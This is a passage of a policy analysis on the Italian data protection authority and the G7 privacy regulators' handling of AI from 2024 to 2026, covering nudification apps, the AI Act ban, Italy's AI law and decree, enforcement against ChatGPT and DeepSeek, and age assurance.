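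The joint text also covers digital literacy, but in one paragraph after a much longer list of duties for companies, which is the better balance. A pupil who has learned to be careful may tell a chatbot less about herself, but she cannot inspect its training data or choose what it is allowed to say. Careful posting is also little help against nudification, because a classmate can take the photo himself. Stanzione's warning about erasure fairly describes what happens to an image once people have copied it, though such a flat statement is odd from the head of an authority that enforces the right to erasure.

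His record in office was less one-sided than these remarks. His orders against Replika and ChatGPT put the burden on the companies. By 2026 he was asking for stronger powers against nudification services, though he still described the underlying problem as cultural.

### Nudification, from enforcement to a ban

On 1 October 2025, a year after the Rome meeting, the Garante issued an urgent order against the British Virgin Islands company behind ClothOff, a nudification website where people upload a photo of someone and receive a fake nude version in a choice of poses. The order declared the company's use of personal data unlawful and immediately restricted the processing of Italian users' data, according to Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*. The Garante found that anyone could use the service, including minors, and that ClothOff did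 not check whether the person in the photo had consented, as Digital Watch's *Italy bans deepfake app that undresses people* explains. The GDPR articles it relied on included the one on privacy by design (Digital Policy Alert, *Italy*), which it had also used against Luka.

The Garante followed this with a formal warning, which Italy's official gazette published as *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026). A report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says the Garante singled out Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, along with ChatGPT and ClothOff. The Garante also reminded providers to design their services so that people can use them in compliance with privacy law.

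The ClothOff order exposed a weakness in the Garante's powers. Its earlier blocks had worked because OpenAI and Luka cut off Italian users themselves. Companies with a reputation and a future in Europe tend to comply, but an offshore company that sells fake nudes has much less reason to. Presenting his annual report to parliament on 2 July 2026, Stanzione said that the Garante urgently needed the power to block connections from Italy to such services, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. He wanted to stop the images from being shared further before the damage became irreparable. He also said that the people who make these images often do not grasp how devastating they are, and blamed sexist stereotypes and poor digital awareness.

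The power he asked for would make a service harder to reach, but it would not remove images already circulating in a school's group chats or stop someone abroad from uploading an Italian girl's photo. It would still be useful against casual users, who probably include many teenagers.

The EU meanwhile banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

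A provider breaks the rule if the purpose of its system is to make such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second condition can cover a general image generator as well as a dedicated site like ClothOff. An organisation or person using the system breaks the rule only by using it to make such material. The wording leaves room for argument over which safeguards are adequate, but it gives an enforcer something to test, unlike the G7 regulators' request for documented limits on a model's outputs.

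The regulators had named the risk two years earlier, but Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to the global outrage over sexual images that Grok produced. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led work on the law, told Euronews (2026) that there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. This complicates the regulators' position that existing privacy law already applies to generative AI. The Garante did apply that law in its ClothOff order, 14 months before the ban took effect, but legislators evidently did not think it was enough.

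European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, accepts that the harms are real but objects to how the EU introduced the ban. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi complains that legislators rushed the ban through an amending law when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. This objection to the process does not show that the rule itself is wrong.

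Enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. In Italy, this role seems to fall more to the cybersecurity agency ACN than to the Garante. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies but the lower for small ones, as Jarovsky notes, so a small nudification site with little revenue risks only a small fine. An Italian authority may struggle to collect even that if the site's owner is in the British Virgin Islands, so the power to block access would still matter under the ban.

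## What followed in Italy and among regulators, October 2024 to December 2026

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities left Rome with a 33-point plan, the *G7 DPAs' Action Plan* for 2024/2025, and promised to evaluate their progress during 2025, including at the next Roundtable in Canada. On AI, they agreed to exchange expertise on how it affects privacy, look for chances to act together, and keep studying its use by children. They also agreed to follow new AI laws, including the role these gave data protection authorities, and to share strategies for supervision and enforcement.

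On enforcement, the regulators would consider new bilateral agreements, share good practice, and explain to one another how each may exchange information in a joint case. They would look for chances to endorse other networks' joint statements and "privacy sweeps", in which many authorities check websites or apps at the same time. Their most ambitious promise was to share information "and/or undertake joint or coordinated enforcement actions" on privacy problems of global significance, though they could keep it by sharing information alone.

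Most of these commitments would be hard to break, since they are only to explore, consider or continue something. The commitment on AI laws is surprisingly modest. In their statement on trustworthy AI, the regulators had insisted that AI governance must include them, but in the plan they promised only to watch whether legislators agreed, and each authority had to argue for that role in its own country.

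### Italy chooses its AI authorities

On 20 March 2025, five months after the Rome meeting, the Italian Senate passed the government's AI bill, which kept AgID and ACN in charge. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, Stanzione (2025) told two committees of the Chamber of Deputies that the legislators had not taken up the Garante's earlier comments. The central bank and the financial market and insurance regulators would join the committee coordinating the AI authorities when it discussed their fields, but the Garante would not.

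By then Stanzione had stopped asking for the Garante to lead. He repeated his August 2024 requests for a seat on the committee and access to the two agencies' files, and offered to send the agencies relevant information in return. He wanted the government to consult the Garante on the national AI strategy and give it a part in regulatory sandboxes. He also asked parliament to designate it for the AI Act's reserved tasks in policing, borders and justice.

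The bill became Law 132 of 23 September 2025. Its article 20 preserves the competences, tasks and powers of the Garante, according to the record of the Senato della Repubblica (2025). The Garante could therefore still use the GDPR against a chatbot, but AgID and ACN became the national AI authorities.

Members of the opposition Democratic Party objected for reasons similar to Stanzione's. Deputati PD argued that a government agency should not manage AI, whoever is in government, and that dividing the powers among several bodies would cause confusion. They wanted a single independent authority, not necessarily the Garante. Cappai (2025), in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, sought a compromise that would divide powers while preserving the Garante's role as guardian of data protection, without hindering other objectives.

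Parliament also required parental consent before children under 14 can use AI (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). In May Stanzione had asked it to add adequate age checks to the clause on minors. Without them, the rule depends on children giving their real age.

The government left the detailed powers to a decree, and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali reviewed the draft on 14 July 2026. The draft made ACN the general market surveillance authority and made the financial regulators responsible for high-risk systems in their sectors. It included the Garante only for the reserved tasks. The Garante's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) was favourable, with four conditions.

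Two of them concerned powers that the draft gave to other authorities. It allowed AgID, ACN and the financial regulators to issue guidelines, and the Garante wanted to do the same in its own field. The draft also put AgID and ACN in charge of Italy's AI sandbox without involving the Garante in projects that use personal data, which the Garante said conflicted with the AI Act.

Under the AI Act, the Garante's new role also makes it a "notified body" for some biometric systems intended for police or immigration authorities, so it may have to assess them before anyone uses them. This is a significant power, close to the prior approval that the Garante lacks over chatbots. As another condition, the Garante asked the government to say whether the state would be directly liable for these assessments.

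The remaining condition referred to the Garante's own procedure for imposing fines, including the rules on where the money goes. Under the Italian privacy code, half of the yearly proceeds goes to a fund for the Garante's inspections, public information and other work on the GDPR. This slightly weakens the regulators' claim in Rome that independence guarantees impartial decisions. An authority that receives part of the fines has some interest in imposing them, even if no board member gains personally.

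The draft's rules on AI at work prohibited employers from leaving decisions such as hiring and dismissal entirely to an automated system, and gave workers a right to an explanation they could understand. The Garante also proposed extending the prohibition to evaluations that significantly affect someone's job. This would matter, for example, to a delivery rider who is never dismissed but gets the worst shifts because of a low rating in the app.

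In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, his July address to the Chamber, Stanzione (2026) presented the outcome as favourably as he could. He called the role of data protection authorities in AI governance "central", even in countries such as Italy that had not given them the general role. He still thought that giving them the general role would have simplified matters and reduced administrative burdens. The reserved fields are important, since an error by a police system can lead to someone being detained. But they leave out most commercial AI, including the chatbots on which the Garante had built its reputation and which it can regulate only through the GDPR.

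Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 came into force on 23 October with the same division of roles, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The Garante thus gained a role in AI governance, as the regulators had asked in Rome, but not a leading one. The Rome statement probably had little influence on this, because the AI Act already contained the reserved tasks when the regulators met. The draft had required AgID, ACN and the financial regulators to arrange an exchange of relevant information with the Garante "where necessary". This is much weaker than the duty to share files that the Garante had wanted since 2024.

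### National cases and a European opinion

The Garante kept using the GDPR while it was losing the argument over the AI Act. In December 2024 it announced the outcome of its ChatGPT investigation, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The investigation, the Garante's best-known AI case, had already changed how ChatGPT treated people's data in 2023. Because OpenAI had since set up its European headquarters in Ireland, the Garante passed the file to the Irish authority to deal with any continuing breaches. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

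The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from which sources, and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It again acted under Italy's own powers, not as part of a G7 action.

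The EDPB coordinated regulators' approach by adopting an opinion on AI models in December 2024, at the request of the Irish authority. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. Developers may rely on legitimate interest, the ground OpenAI had chosen in 2023, to train a model, but only if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary, and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Training a model unlawfully can also make its later use unlawful, unless the developer has anonymized the model.

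The opinion thus accepted in principle the legal ground on which the Garante had reserved judgement when it let ChatGPT return. It did not decide whether any particular company met the test, and it has no force in Canada, Japan or the United States. The Global Privacy Assembly, which has a wider membership, met in Seoul in September 2025 and adopted resolutions on the use of personal data to train AI models and on human oversight of automated decisions.

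### A library of closed cases

The G7's enforcement group worked on ways for regulators to cooperate. In the communiqué from their meeting in Canada, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) described a common format for sharing cases. It would cover planned and ongoing investigations as well as results, so that regulators could spot shared problems early. If this format had existed in March 2023, the Garante could have used it to warn its counterparts before acting against ChatGPT.

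The regulators then planned a narrower repository. In their action plan for 2026, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) referred to "completed enforcement cases" and listed legal and practical obstacles still to discuss. By June 2026 Japan's authority had set up a repository of *public* cases, according to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026). A lawyer in Ottawa who wants to know how the Italian authority reasoned about age checks will find the repository useful, particularly if the decision is in Italian. But it does not help two regulators investigate the same company at the same time, which was the harder part of the Rome plan.

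The regulators made more progress on bilateral agreements. In December 2025 Canada's commissioner signed a declaration of cooperation with France's authority, the CNIL, and a memorandum with Japan's, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable* (2025). Both make it easier to share information. The regulators also promised to build on the results of the Global Privacy Enforcement Network's 2025 sweep on children's privacy, as the Rome plan had suggested. None of the Roundtable's later communiqués or action plans reports a joint G7 enforcement action against an AI company.

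### Canada and Paris

The Roundtable met in Canada on 18 and 19 June 2025, and its main text differed in tone from the Rome text. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025) presents privacy as good for business. The regulators argue that people adopt products they trust, so a company that builds in privacy from the start can expect more customers, and one that neglects it may lose its place in the market. They encourage companies to practise privacy by design even where no law requires it.

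This is partly true, but the regulators offer no evidence of how large the effect is, and the history of ChatGPT does not support their claim, since it attracted an enormous public before it had a privacy notice that satisfied the Garante. They also claim that "there will always be a pragmatic, operationalizable, and privacy-respectful path" to achieving technology's promise, but some products have no such path. For example, a search engine that identifies any passer-by from a photo cannot respect that person's privacy and still do what its customers pay for.

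The part on children is more concrete than the Rome statement. The regulators suggest limiting the tracking of users known to be children, explaining privacy in words suited to a child's age, and avoiding designs that steer children into poor choices. They also mention age assurance, which they had left out in Rome, and say companies should use it only when necessary and proportionate.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities took up age assurance more fully in Paris on 25 and 26 June 2026. By then the G7's digital ministers had called effective age assurance "key" to the safety of minors online. The authorities' *Statement for Privacy-Preserving Age Assurance* accepts that such checks can be appropriate where the law sets a minimum age or where less intrusive measures would not protect children as well. But it warns that indiscriminate use could seriously threaten people's rights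 and freedoms. Under the statement, a company should collect only the information it needs to determine a user's age, and should not use the check to identify or track people or reuse the result for another purpose.

Under these principles, a site could not scan a visitor's identity card to confirm that he is over 18 and then keep his date of birth to target advertising. The principles are less useful for choosing an age-check method, as OpenAI had to do in 2023. The regulators ask for methods that are accurate and proportionate, but do not say how many children a check may let through or how many adults it may wrongly turn away.

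Deepfakes were also on the agenda in Paris. The regulators noted that "some" authorities had taken enforcement action, which is consistent with the Garante's order against ClothOff, and that some had encouraged parents to share fewer pictures of their children. They did not announce any joint action. CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026) explains that they adopted a paper on children's privacy and connected home devices. They also discussed smart glasses, on which the CNIL had compiled the members' approaches.

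The regulators moved slowly on newer forms of AI, such as agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent might find a hotel, log in to the user's email and pay for the room. These systems raise awkward questions for privacy law because one company may have built the model, another the agent and a third the booking tool, and all of them may handle the user's data. If the agent sends the user's passport number to the wrong hotel, regulators must work out which company is responsible.

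At the Canadian meeting in June 2025, the regulators had already put agentic AI on the technology group's list. That December, Germany's federal authority announced joint projects on AI agents, cybersecurity and smart glasses, according to MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025). The action plan described these subjects more cautiously, as ones that "may warrant further collaboration". In Paris the regulators discussed the autonomy of agents, their complicated supply chains and the loss of human intervention, and agreed to keep sharing information. They issued no joint statement on agents, as A&O Shearman's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues* notes. In Tokyo in 2023, they had adopted a statement on generative AI seven months after ChatGPT's release.

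The call for a place in AI governance also disappeared from the communiqués of 2025 and 2026, the statements on responsible innovation and age assurance, and the action plan for 2026. The closest is the Canadian communiqué's offer to support the G7's leaders and ministers "where our expertise can help achieve shared objectives". The timing is odd, because EU countries had until August 2025 to name their AI authorities, and the Canadian meeting was the Roundtable's last before that deadline. The regulators gave no reason. The G7's leaders were by then more interested in speeding up AI adoption, which may have made a claim to new powers less welcome, and the American member had little reason to press it. The FTC will chair the next Roundtable, in the United States in 2027.

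### Three members and no new money

Stanzione had based his case on independence, and in 2026 the Garante's own position became more difficult. Guido Scorza resigned from its board in January, during inquiries into the board's spending. Neither the inquiries nor his resignation establishes that he or his colleagues did anything wrong. But a regulator that asks for power because it is independent of politics depends on public confidence in its members as well as on its legal status.

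Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026) records Stanzione presenting the annual report in Rome on 2 July 2026, when the board consisted of him, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) describes AI as the force behind a year of rapid change and lists work on companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in schools. The three board members were in the sixth year of their term, so parliament will soon have to elect a new board.

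A shortage of money also limits the Garante's independence. The draft decree gave it new duties under the AI Act but no additional funds, as the law of 2025 required. Stanzione told the deputies in July that the disproportion between the Garante's tasks and its resources was "dramatic" and growing. He was concerned above all about its staff, which he called very small even compared with those of its counterparts elsewhere in the EU. The government cannot tell the Garante how to decide a case about police facial recognition, but the Garante's independence will do little for the people the cameras record if it has no staff free to examine the system.
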